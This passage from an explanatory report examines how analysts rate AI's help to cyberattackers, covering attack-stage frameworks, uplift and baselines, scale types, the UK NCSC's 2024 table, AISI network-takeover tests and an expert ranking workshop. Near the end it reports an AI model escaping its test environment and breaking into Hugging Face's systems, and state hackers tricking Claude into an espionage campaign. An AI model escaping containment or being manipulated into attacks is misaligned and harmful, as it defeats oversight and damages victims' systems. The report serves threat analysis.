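# Scoring methods for threat assessment of AI-assisted cyberattacks

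## What do analysts rate when they assess AI-assisted cyberattacks?

Analysts who assess the threat of AI-assisted cyberattacks judge how much artificial intelligence, now mostly large language models, helps people who break into computer systems. Government agencies, expert panels, AI companies and security contractors publish such judgements. Some give a single score to an attacker or a model, but many rate each step of an attack with a word such as "minimal" or "significant". The word's meaning depends on how the analyst divides the attack into steps, what the analyst is rating (such as the model's skill or the damage it leads to), and what kind of scale the word belongs to.

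### An intrusion in stages

In an invented example, a small group wants the design drawings of a company that makes industrial pumps. The group reads the company's website and the staff's public profiles, and chooses a clerk in the accounts department as its target. It rents a server, hides a malicious program in a document that looks like an invoice, and emails the document to the clerk with a plausible covering note. When the clerk opens the document, the program runs, sets itself to start whenever the computer starts, and contacts the rented server for instructions. From here the group works by hand. It gains administrator rights on the clerk's machine, switches off logging that might reveal its activity, collects passwords and maps the network. Then it moves to the server where the engineers keep their files, a step that security analysts call lateral movement. It packs the drawings into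 an archive and sends it out of the network, which is called exfiltration.

AI could help at almost any stage of an attack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's threat analysts had catalogued. People asked for information about a target organisation's personnel, more persuasive business emails, help with malicious scripts, and ways to find sensitive documents in large stores of data.

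An analyst who wants to rate that help stage by stage can divide the attack in two well-known ways. The older one comes from the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) adapted the "kill chain" of US military targeting (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) to intrusions, which they divided into seven stages in a fixed order. The military process is called a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. Hutchins and colleagues reasoned that an intruder also has to get through every stage, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attack. They also warned against fixating on a single impressive step. An intruder may use a brand-new exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and still fail because the rest of the operation reuses tools that the defenders already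 recognise. Similarly, a large improvement from AI at one stage ought to make no difference if the attack fails at the next.

The other scheme is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, began it in 2013 to record what well-resourced intruders did on Windows networks. ATT&CK has two main levels. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a "tactic", which is MITRE's word for a stage, as the "why" of an action, and a technique as the "how". Stealing passwords is a stage; copying them out of a machine's memory is a technique within it. Unlike the kill chain, ATT&CK puts its stages in no fixed order, and a given intrusion may skip some of them. Version 18, which MITRE released in October 2025 according to SecurityWeek (2025), has 14 stages. The attack on the pump maker fits the two schemes roughly like this:

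| What the group does | Kill chain | ATT&CK version 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies the company, picks the clerk | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| Rents a server, prepares the document | Weaponization | Resource development |
| Emails the document | Delivery | Initial access |
| The clerk opens it and the program runs | Exploitation | Execution |
| The program sets itself to restart | Installation | Persistence |
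| The program contacts the rented server | Command and control | Command and control |
| Gains administrator rights | Actions on objectives | Privilege escalation |
| Switches off logging | Actions on objectives | Defense evasion |
| Collects passwords | Actions on objectives | Credential access |
| Maps the network | Actions on objectives | Discovery |
| Moves to the engineers' server | Actions on objectives | Lateral movement |
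| Packs up the drawings | Actions on objectives | Collection |
| Sends them out | Actions on objectives | Exfiltration |
| (Nothing here; a ransomware gang would now encrypt the files) | Actions on objectives | Impact |

Eight of ATT&CK's stages, including exfiltration and lateral movement, fall within the last stage of the seven-stage kill chain, so an analyst using the kill chain can't rate them separately, even though they can differ in how strongly they indicate risk. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorted 13,873 actions taken by 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had banned for malicious cyber activity. Exfiltration made up 2.8% of the actions and lateral movement only 0.7%, but lateral movement was the strongest marker of an account that Anthropic scored as high-risk.

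ATT&CK's stages also vary in size and change between versions. In a 14-stage edition of the matrix, MITRE lists 47 techniques under defense evasion and 9 under lateral movement, so a single rating for each covers very different amounts of behaviour. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that version 19 split defense evasion into two stages in April 2026, stealth and defense impairment. MITRE defines stealth as hiding one's actions so that they look normal, and defense impairment as breaking the security tools themselves. Version 20, which MITRE dates to 13 October 2026, keeps the 15 stages and adds techniques that involve AI. A 2025 rating of "defense evasion" therefore has no single counterpart in the current catalogue.

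### Threat, risk, uplift and baseline

Most of the field can take its general vocabulary from the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guide defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, its people or the nation through an information system. Harm only has to be possible for something to count as a threat, whereas risk is typically a function of how much harm an event would do and how likely it is to occur. For deliberate attacks, NIST bases the likelihood on the adversary's intent, capability and targeting. AI acts most directly on capability, so a rating of AI's help covers one of the three factors in likelihood, which is itself one of the two parts of risk.

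In practice, people use "threat" more loosely than this. NIST's glossary entry *threat* collects definitions from many of the institute's publications, and one definition equates a threat with "the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event occurring", which is close to what the *Guide* treats as a component of risk. Readers of a "threat rating" therefore have to check which sense the analyst meant.

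Uplift is how much AI improves an attacker's ability over the baseline, which is what the same attacker could do without AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that the group attacking the pump maker writes badly in the clerk's language and fools 2 recipients in 100 unaided, but 8 in 100 with a model's help. Its uplift is six percentage points, or a factor of four. A practised fraud gang using the same model goes from 10 in 100 to 11, an uplift of one percentage point, or a factor of 1.1. The gang gains far less from the AI but is still more dangerous, because it fools more recipients.

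Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, where AI lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, where it makes attacks faster or more numerous. They concluded in 2025 that AI mainly added speed and scale. For example, AI might make each of the fraud gang's messages almost no more effective but let the gang send ten times as many.

An uplift rating depends as much on the choice of baseline as on the choice of attacker. One measure that Rodriguez and colleagues propose compares how long an AI takes to do a task with how long a human or non-AI tools take. A company deciding whether to release a new model might prefer to compare it with the models attackers can already get, which will usually give a smaller uplift for the same model.

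### Four things a rating may describe

Analysts who rate "AI in cyberattacks" may be rating what a model can do in a test, how much more a particular actor can do with it, what use of AI investigators see in real attacks, or how much harm to expect. They gather evidence for each in a different way.

Test results are the easiest to produce. Rodriguez and colleagues gave an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 hacking challenges from an outside supplier, and it solved 11: both of the trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 of medium difficulty and 1 of 12 hard ones. Current models are much stronger. The challenges tested the model in a controlled setting with no attacker, so the results don't measure uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues also complain that defenders can't tell from a good score on such a challenge how to respond.

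To estimate uplift, an analyst has to specify an actor and a baseline. To measure observed use, the analyst counts cases, and the count depends on which cases the analyst can see. Guru and colleagues, for example, could see only what people did with Claude, and they included only banned accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify. To estimate expected harm, the analyst needs a likelihood and a loss, both of which depend on the victim as well as the attacker.

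The covering note to the clerk shows how much the four can differ. It is a phishing message, one that tricks its recipient into opening something or giving something away. In a test, a current model would very probably earn a high rating for it, since language models are best at writing text like a short, polite, error-free note about an invoice. On the figures above, the uplift is large for the group with poor language skills and small for the practised gang.

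Rating observed use can lead to yet another conclusion. Guru and colleagues found that phishing fell by 8.6% between the first and second halves of their year of data. They also found that accounts with the highest risk scores used spearphishing (phishing tailored to its recipient) about as often as accounts with the lowest. An analyst might conclude that AI-assisted phishing is common, declining slightly and a poor indicator of a dangerous attacker. Rodriguez and colleagues nonetheless included phishing among their seven representative attack patterns, which they chose for prevalence, severity and the likelihood that AI would help. Both assessments can be right, because counting what banned users did in one year doesn't measure how much AI could improve phishing.

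Expected harm is the chance of an attempt, multiplied by its chance of success and the resulting loss. Suppose the pump maker estimates a 20% chance that somebody sends the clerk such a message this year. It puts the chance that the message leads to a theft at 5% without AI and 10% with it, and the loss at £1 million. The expected loss is 0.20 × 0.05 × £1 million = £10,000 without AI, and £20,000 with it. If the company sets its computers to block programs that arrive inside documents, and the chances of success drop to 0.5% and 1%, the expected loss is £1,000 without AI and £2,000 with it. AI doubles the attackers' success rate in both cases, so the uplift is the same by that measure, but it adds £10,000 to the expected loss in the first case and £1,000 in the second.

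### Nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In the 1940s the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales into four types, whose names are still used. Hand explains in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) that the types are distinguished by which changes to the numbers leave their meaning intact. For example, length can be measured equally well in inches or centimetres, so a sound conclusion about length should hold in either unit.

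The values on a nominal scale are only names. ATT&CK numbers phishing T1566 and the abuse of remote services T1021. The order of these numbers has no meaning, so MITRE could renumber every technique without losing information, as long as no two shared a number. NIST's types of threat source (hostile attack, human error, structural failure, natural disaster) are also nominal.

An ordinal scale ranks its categories but doesn't fix the distances between them. Guru and colleagues place attackers in low, medium, high and critical tiers. Critical is worse than high, but nobody has established that the step from high to critical equals the step from low to medium, so the tiers could just as well be numbered 1, 2, 10, 500 as 1, 2, 3, 4. Renumbering them leaves the median in the same tier but can move the average to a different one. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* therefore lists the median for ordinal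 scales in its summary table and introduces the arithmetic mean only with interval scales. Analysts who add up ordinal ratings are assuming that the steps are equal.

Interval scales, such as the time stamps in computer logs, have equal steps but an arbitrary zero. Unix systems count seconds from the start of 1970, while Windows counts much smaller units from the start of 1601. Both give the same length of time between a break-in and the theft that followed. But calling one time stamp twice another is meaningless, because the ratio depends on which starting date the system uses.

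A ratio scale has a true zero, meaning none of the quantity being measured, so ratios between values also make sense. Hours of work, money lost and the number of machines an attacker controls are all on ratio scales. For example, forty hours of work is twice as much as twenty.

Expressing a rating as a number can make its scale seem stronger than it is. Anthropic's tiers are based on a risk score from 0 to 100, and Guru and colleagues report that this score averages 56.4 for the accounts that used Claude for lateral movement and 46.8 for all accounts. Comparing these averages assumes that a ten-point difference means the same at the bottom of the range as at the top. The count of 11 solved challenges is on a ratio scale, but as a measure of hacking skill it is at best ordinal, because a hard challenge adds as much to the total as a trivial one.

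Not all statisticians treat Stevens's scheme as a set of strict rules. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) objected in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that designers of statistical software had revived it without addressing the classical criticisms or later developments in data analysis. The example of the 11 challenges suggests a reason for caution, since the same number can change type depending on the question. The scheme is still a useful reminder that arithmetic on ratings in words may not be valid.

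### Who uses the ratings

Defenders use ratings to decide where to spend. Hutchins and colleagues drew up a grid whose rows are the seven stages of an attack and whose columns are the things a defender can do to it: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive or destroy. An empty cell shows a defence that is missing at that stage, where the defender might invest. Rodriguez and colleagues want to add to such planning an estimate of which stages AI makes easier for the attacker, especially bottleneck stages, whose difficulty has so far held attackers back. NIST also lists decisions with higher stakes than a purchase, such as whether to authorise a system to operate. All these decisions require an estimate of the expected harm to one particular organisation, and a general rating of how much AI helps attackers can supply only part of that.

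Governments warn a whole country rather than the operators of a single network, so it makes sense for them to rate AI's uplift to broad groups of attackers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, published a table of how much AI is likely to help each class of attacker at each stage of an attack.

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Before release, there is no real-world misuse of the model to count, so companies have to rely on tests and estimates of uplift. Guru and colleagues mention that Anthropic studied the offensive abilities of its most capable model before releasing it to the wider public. After release, a company can observe how people use the model. Anthropic used the analysis of banned accounts to expand its automated detectors of dangerous behaviour. It also blocks some requests outright on its most capable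 models, such as requests to develop ransomware, and uses a verification programme for riskier requests that defenders might also have reason to make.

The company's purpose also shaped the score. Guru and colleagues wanted to flag users who had built working malware, even when they had no evidence of a victim. They state that their scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed, so a "critical" rating means only that a case deserves attention.

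## How does the UK government's table rate AI's help at each stage, and how has it held up?

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that deals with computer security, published its table of AI's help to attackers on 24 January 2024. The table appeared in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a short assessment based on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. The ratings cover the two years after publication.

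| Stage | Highly capable states | Capable states, companies selling to states, organised criminals | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant (from low base) |
| Tools (malware, exploits) | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate (from low base) |
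| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | No uplift |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The cells shorten the NCSC's terms, which a key below its table puts in order: minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift, significant uplift.

Each row shows who gains most from AI at one stage. In social engineering (manipulating people into doing or revealing something useful to the attacker), the least skilled attackers gain most. Each column shows the stages at which one class of attacker gains. If the group attacking the pump maker belongs in the right-hand column, AI should help it a lot with the note to the clerk and somewhat with studying the company and handling the stolen drawings. The group would still have to rely on its own skill to get from the clerk's computer to the engineers' server.

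The rows are much coarser than ATT&CK's stages. The table has no row for gaining administrator rights, evading detection or damaging the victim's systems. It puts passwords in the same row as phishing, although copying passwords out of a machine's memory is quite different work from tricking a clerk.

### The reasons for the ratings

The high ratings in social engineering reflect what language models could already do in early 2024. The NCSC noted that generative AI could hold a convincing exchange with a victim and write lure documents without the translation, spelling and grammar mistakes that often give phishing away. Public models were good enough for simple operations such as spearphishing, so attackers didn't have to build anything. This would explain why novices get the highest rating in the table, since a group that writes badly in the victim's language has the most mistakes to remove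 and can use any chatbot to do it.

The NCSC gave less explanation for the low ratings in lateral movement. It covered the stage in a single passage, together with malware, exploit development and vulnerability research (the search for unknown flaws in software). It thought AI would probably make existing techniques in all four areas more efficient, but that the work would still depend on human experts, so any limited gain would very probably go to attackers who were already capable. A possible reason specific to lateral movement, which the NCSC didn't give, is that a model can write an email without knowing anything about the victim's network, whereas intruders moving between machines have to react to what they find on each one, and the chatbots of 2023 could do little of that.

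The ratings were low because the NCSC expected the more sophisticated uses of AI to require good training data, expertise in both AI and hacking, and money. For example, AI could produce malware that evades security filters, but only if someone trained it on good examples of exploits. The NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" that highly capable states had collections of malware large enough for this, which is presumably why the table uses the same phrase for those states in the tools row.

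The passage on human expertise also fits that row badly because it confines the gain to capable attackers, while the table gives novices a moderate uplift in tools and organised criminals only a minimal one. The NCSC may have expected novices to buy better tools. It was almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay, and a note at the foot of the middle column mentions the same trade. If so, the novices' rating mostly reflects a change in the criminal market rather than what a novice can do with a model.

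Exfiltration has the same rating in all three columns. The NCSC based it on AI's ability to summarise data quickly, which lets intruders pick out the valuable files and use what they have stolen. In the pump maker's case, that means finding the drawings among thousands of other documents. ATT&CK would put most of this under discovery and collection, so defenders would prepare for the wrong threat if they took the rating to mean that AI helps get data past a firewall.

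### The wording of the cells

The key ranks "uplift" above "moderate uplift", which is easy to get wrong because in ordinary English moderate uplift is just one kind of uplift. A reader who overlooks the key could easily conclude that AI helps states more with reconnaissance than with exfiltration, when the NCSC meant the reverse.

The NCSC's text doesn't match its table. In the text, the less advanced states and most commercial suppliers gain "moderate capability uplift" in social engineering, reconnaissance and exfiltration, but the table gives them moderate uplift only in reconnaissance and the higher level in the other two. The text also gives established criminal groups "some uplift", a phrase that doesn't appear in the table. Either the analysts changed their assessment between the table and the text, or they used "moderate" in its everyday sense a few paragraphs after defining it as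 a technical term.

Two of the entries aren't in the key. "No uplift" causes little trouble, because it plainly belongs below "minimal". "Realistic possibility of uplift" has no place in the order, because it gives the likelihood of uplift, while the other cells give its size. It could mean a fair chance of the third level in the key, or a fair chance of any improvement. On either reading, it's unclear whether it ranks above or below the "minimal uplift" in the next cell. A fair chance of a large gain may matter more or less to a defender than a certain small gain, depending on what the defender has to protect.

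Two cells add "from low base", meaning that a novice can improve a lot and still not be very good. The NCSC didn't specify the baseline for measuring uplift. The table's heading refers to uplift "caused by AI over next two years", but the NCSC also stated that attackers of every type were already using AI. For a criminal who had been writing phishing emails with a chatbot since early 2023, the uplift includes everything the chatbot had already added if the baseline is the criminal without any AI, but only what later models would add if the baseline is the criminal in January 2024. The NCSC also didn't define the levels in terms of hours saved, success rates or any other quantity. The table is therefore an ordinal scale at best, and one cell doesn't fit on that scale.

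### The probability yardstick

"Realistic possibility" does have an exact meaning. It comes from the probability yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office that sets standards for intelligence analysts across the British government. The NCSC uses the yardstick for all its judgements. In the version that the government has published, the terms have these ranges:

| Term | Probability |
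|---|---|
| Remote chance | 5% or less |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

There are gaps between the ranges, so an analyst who puts the chance of something at 78% has to round up or down. A "realistic possibility" means slightly less likely than not, which many people wouldn't guess from the words.

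The yardstick only covers how likely a judgement is to be true, while the table's entries, apart from the one odd cell, give the size of the uplift without a probability. The text only occasionally gives both. The NCSC wrote that less-skilled attackers would "almost certainly" gain significant uplift in operations such as spearphishing, which amounts to a 95% chance or better of the highest level in the key. It gave no probability for "minimal uplift" in lateral movement, so readers can't tell how likely it thought a larger uplift was.

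The terms also affect how harshly to judge a mistake. The 2024 assessment contains nine judgements with "almost certain" or "almost certainly". If each had a 95% chance of being right and they were independent, the chance of all nine being right would be 0.95⁹, or about 63%. In fact, most of them depend on how fast AI improves, so they would tend to be right or wrong together. One wrong judgement among the nine would be little reason to criticise the analysts, but four or five would suggest that they had misread the technology.

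### The assessments of 2025 and 2026

The NCSC published its next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, on 7 May 2025. It builds on the earlier one but has no table and no ratings by stage. It also doesn't mention lateral movement, so readers can't tell from it whether the NCSC still expected "no uplift" for novices at that stage.

In 2024 the NCSC grouped vulnerability research with tools, where it expected AI to give organised criminals minimal help. Sixteen months later it thought it highly likely that the most significant development would come from AI that helps attackers find software flaws and write exploits for them. Much of its concern was about flaws that are already public. When a software company issues a fix, attackers can work out what the flaw was and attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix. The time between disclosure and attack had already shrunk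 to days, and the NCSC was almost certain that AI would shorten it further. If the pump maker is a week late in updating its mail server, an intruder may not need to fool the clerk.

The list of things that attackers already did with AI now also included "processing exfiltrated data", a more accurate name for what the exfiltration row had been about. In 2024 the NCSC had based its ratings on the assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", its term for systems with effects on the scale of artificial general intelligence. In 2025 it warned instead that "Technical surprise is likely".

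The NCSC also judged that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely to be developed by 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a 25–35% chance.

The NCSC has since extended its horizon to 2028. In a June 2026 lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, cited an NCSC assessment that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology across the country's critical infrastructure. RUSI's summary of the lecture, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, doesn't name the assessment. The obvious candidate is a report on trends and projections in AI-enabled threats, which the NCSC published alongside its yearly review on 3 November 2026, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Horne may have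 been drawing on a draft of that report or on earlier unpublished work.

Coverage of the November judgements shows how easily a yardstick term can be changed when it is reported to the public. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* quotes the NCSC as calling it "highly likely" that financially motivated hackers will use AI-powered malware against power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, reports that such malware "will likely" feature in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure. On the yardstick, "highly likely" means 80–90% and "likely" means 55–75%, though the two terms sound much the same in conversation.

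These newer judgements are easier to check than the table because they concern events. One example is whether a ransomware attack on a British hospital will have used AI-powered malware by the end of 2028, though checking this requires deciding how much AI makes malware "AI-powered".

### A simulated network attack in 32 steps

The most detailed public evidence on the stages that the NCSC rated lowest comes from another part of the British government, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most capable AI models. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the entire network. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that the network has four sections and about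 20 machines, and that the attack begins after the intruder has gained access. The test therefore leaves out the initial break-in and starts roughly where the pump maker's attackers began to work by hand. Taking over a network of this size requires a good deal of lateral movement.

The model works alone, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). In April 2026 AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeovers. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

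By May the figures had risen. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 6 successes in 10 attempts for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos Preview also completed AISI's second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system called "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65% with 3 successes in 10, and from about 26% to 88% with 6. The two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be equally good at taking over the first simulation's network, though both can clearly do it.

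In July AISI tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. The best of them, GLM-5.2, cost about $46 per attempt. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped making progress. AISI can't tell from this kind of result whether a model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. The average number of steps also doesn't show which steps a model failed or how hard they were.

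The simulated network has no defenders who respond to an attack and no defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. These conditions make attacks easier, so AISI declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. A September test by Irregular, a contractor that tests advanced models for security risks, suggests that this caution was right. Irregular gave OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra single tasks and longer scenarios. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success was 100% in both simulated network attacks and vulnerability research, but 52% in evasion, compared with 51% for the model's predecessor. GPT-6 Astra didn't succeed against any fully hardened target. Evasion, the skill that improved least, isn't required in AISI's simulation or rated in the NCSC's table.

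### The ratings against later evidence

The NCSC's table covered the two years to January 2026. Every complete network takeover by a model acting alone came after that, so those takeovers don't show that the "minimal uplift" ratings were wrong. The ratings for lateral movement were certainly out of date by April. It is harder to judge whether they were wrong during the two years, and that depends on what weaker models could do.

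Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, two months before the period ended. AISI found that GLM-5.2 gets about as far on the network as Opus 4.5 does, which suggests that Opus 4.5 could do roughly the first third of the attack unaided. That casts some doubt on the "no uplift" rating for novices, which a single clear case of help would refute. But AISI tested the model alone and didn't compare novices with and without it, so its result isn't a clear case of help. Anthropic's records of banned accounts show that some people used Claude for lateral movement, but not what they could have done without it.

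*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by the American research organisation RAND that compared people with and without AI. Participants had up to eight hours for capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into a deliberately weak system to retrieve a hidden item, and those with AI used leading chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges, including people with some background in security. The result doesn't prove that the uplift was zero, and the challenges didn't specifically test lateral movement. Still, it fits the NCSC's low expectations for novices in technical work quite well, and it falls within the two years.

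Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer, with Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The user gave plain instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking and did little else except deal with hung processes. The NCSC's low ratings for novices may therefore have been about right in August 2025 but badly out of date by April 2026.

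This result also undermines the table's columns, which sort attackers by skill because the NCSC expected skill to determine how much they could get out of AI. When the software does the whole task, a novice and an expert get much the same result, so the novice's uplift is larger because the novice could do so little before.

The later evidence most directly contradicts the NCSC's reasoning. In 2024 the NCSC expected that only attackers with money, expertise and good data of their own would benefit from AI in sophisticated attacks up to 2025. But the models that took over AISI's network and solved RAND's challenges were general-purpose commercial products, and no attacker had to supply a collection of malware to train them. The NCSC had partly anticipated this, seeing a "realistic possibility" (just under an even chance) that data and expertise would matter less over time as better models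 spread.

A defender of the table could also point out that the NCSC assumed there would be no breakthrough. It said that a breakthrough could have significant implications for malware and for exploits of unknown flaws, so the ratings in the tools row were explicitly conditional. But it didn't define a breakthrough, so test results can't settle whether the models of 2026 are one, and therefore whether the ratings failed or no longer apply.

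The most prominent judgement of 2024 is no easier to check. The NCSC was almost certain that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, but it didn't say how to measure the increase or separate AI's part in it. In its annual review late that year, the NCSC (2024) treated the matter as settled and stated that criminals were already using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. The NCSC came closest to offering a test near the end of the assessment, where it wrote that growth in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI effectively.

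The NCSC's figures show why that test doesn't work. It counted 89 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the year to August 2025, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. For the year to August 2026, ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives 80. The test would imply that AI helped attackers much more in 2025 and then much less in 2026, even though the models had become far more capable. The count much more likely depends on other things, such as what victims report, which groups are active, and how the NCSC classes an incident. Nationally significant attacks fell from nearly half of the incidents it handled to under a quarter, which may reflect a change in its procedures as much as a change in the attacks.

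The rating for social engineering is similarly hard to confirm. Few people would dispute that AI gives "significant uplift" to attackers who write badly, but the NCSC's incident counts don't record how often such attackers succeeded with and without a model between 2024 and 2026.

One of the NCSC's broad judgements has held up, by its own account. In 2024 it expected the threat to come from better versions of existing methods. Its annual review in October 2025 found that attackers had mostly used AI this way, the Insurance Times reported, and Horne repeated the point in November 2026. The NCSC is assessing its own forecast here, although Irregular's and AISI's tests don't contradict its conclusion.

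The NCSC's remaining judgement, made in 2025, was that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027. This still looked right at the end of 2025. Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* (2025) reported that such attacks remained out of reach, and that even in the espionage campaign GTG-1002, Chinese state hackers had to trick Claude into taking part. Then, in July 2026, an AI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says the model "autonomously completed the cyber kill chain in the real world". Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has a reason to use strong language, but its description is hard to reconcile with the NCSC's view that skilled people would have to stay involved.

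Whether the case counts against the NCSC depends on what it meant by an attack. It was writing about threat actors who automate their operations, and no threat actor had set the model a target at Hugging Face. But the model did find new flaws and use them against a real company, which is the technical part of what the NCSC thought unlikely. Even if the case counts, it is weak evidence that the NCSC judged badly, because events with a 25–35% chance should happen about three times in ten. Testing whether the NCSC's "unlikely" means 25–35% would require collecting many such judgements and counting how many came true, and most of those in the 2024 and 2025 assessments are too loosely worded to include.

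## How do expert panels rank AI-assisted attacks?

The NCSC published its analysts' joint conclusions without showing how they arrived at any one rating. Some academic researchers have instead asked a group of experts for ratings, combined them with a published formula and printed the resulting ranking, so readers can separate the experts' judgments from the effect of the formula. The two main rankings of this kind date from before ChatGPT, so they are good evidence of what specialists believed at the time but not of what current models can do.

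### The University College London workshop

In February 2019 a research centre at University College London brought together 31 people for two days to rank the crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues (2020), in *AI-enabled future crime*, describe the procedure. Fourteen delegates came from universities, ten from public bodies (including the police, the defence ministry's laboratory and the NCSC) and seven from companies. They split into mixed groups of four to six, and each group rated the crimes on four dimensions:

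- **Harm** is the damage to the victim or to society.
- **Criminal profit** is how far the crime achieves the criminal's aim, which may be money, terror or a ruined reputation.
- **Achievability** is how feasible the crime is, given the technology and how easily criminals can get it.
- **Defeatability** is how hard the crime is to prevent, detect or make unprofitable. The name is misleading, because a high score means that the crime is difficult to defeat.

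The groups had to judge each dimension separately. When they judged harm, for example, they assumed the crime had succeeded, even if they thought success was unlikely.

The groups recorded their judgements using a simplified form of Q-sorting, a ranking method from psychology. Each group had one grid per dimension, with 16 squares in seven columns of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The delegates wrote each crime on a sticky note and placed it in a square, with the least worrying crimes on the left and the most worrying on the right. They could move the notes as new crimes came up, but the far-right column had room for only one crime.

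After the workshop, Caldwell and colleagues scored the columns from −3 to +3, merged near-duplicates such as "drone swarms" and "autonomous attack drones", and averaged each crime's scores across the groups. They then standardised the averages within each dimension, which means subtracting the mean of all the crimes and dividing by the standard deviation. Finally, they gave each crime a combined score:

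min(achievability + defeatability, harm + profit)

One of the crimes was tailored phishing, meaning spearphishing with AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that six groups scored its achievability at +2, +1, +3, +2, +1 and +3, an average of 2. If the mean for all crimes is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 1.2, the standardised score is (2 − 0.2) / 1.2 = 1.5. The delegates rated phishing high for profit and defeatability but only just above average for harm, so suppose its other standardised scores are 1.2 for profit, 0.9 for defeatability and 0.2 for harm. The combined score is the smaller of two sums, achievability plus defeatability and harm plus profit, which gives min(1.5 + 0.9, 0.2 + 1.2) = min(2.4, 1.4) = 1.4.

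Caldwell and colleagues use achievability plus defeatability to measure how likely a crime is to succeed, and harm plus profit to measure its impact. They take the smaller sum, which picks out crimes that are both likely to succeed and serious. Evading AI detection systems was hard to defeat but ended up in the bottom group because the delegates saw little harm or profit in it. Within each sum, however, a high score can still offset a low one. The delegates thought that ordinary barriers would stop driverless cars used as weapons, but the attacks seemed so easy to carry out that they still reached the top group of six crimes.

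The minimum rule also means that some changes don't affect the score. In the phishing example, the attack could become far easier to carry out and the combined score would stay at 1.4, because harm plus profit is the smaller sum.

The delegates ranked audio and video impersonation as the most worrying crime overall and also placed tailored phishing in the top group. They ranked "learning-based cyber attacks", the entry closest to a full network intrusion, in the middle. In these attacks, AI would probe many systems at once for weaknesses and then attack them all. The delegates thought this would be harmful and profitable but were less sure that anyone could do it.

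Caldwell and colleagues call the combined score only broadly indicative because they had no firm basis for weighting the four dimensions. They also doubt that the "profit" of a terrorist attack is comparable with that of embezzlement, and they think current events influenced the ratings. During the workshop, news broke of an AI text generator that its creators considered too dangerous to release, which strengthened the delegates' view that AI-written fake news was achievable.

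### Why a forced distribution can't show growth

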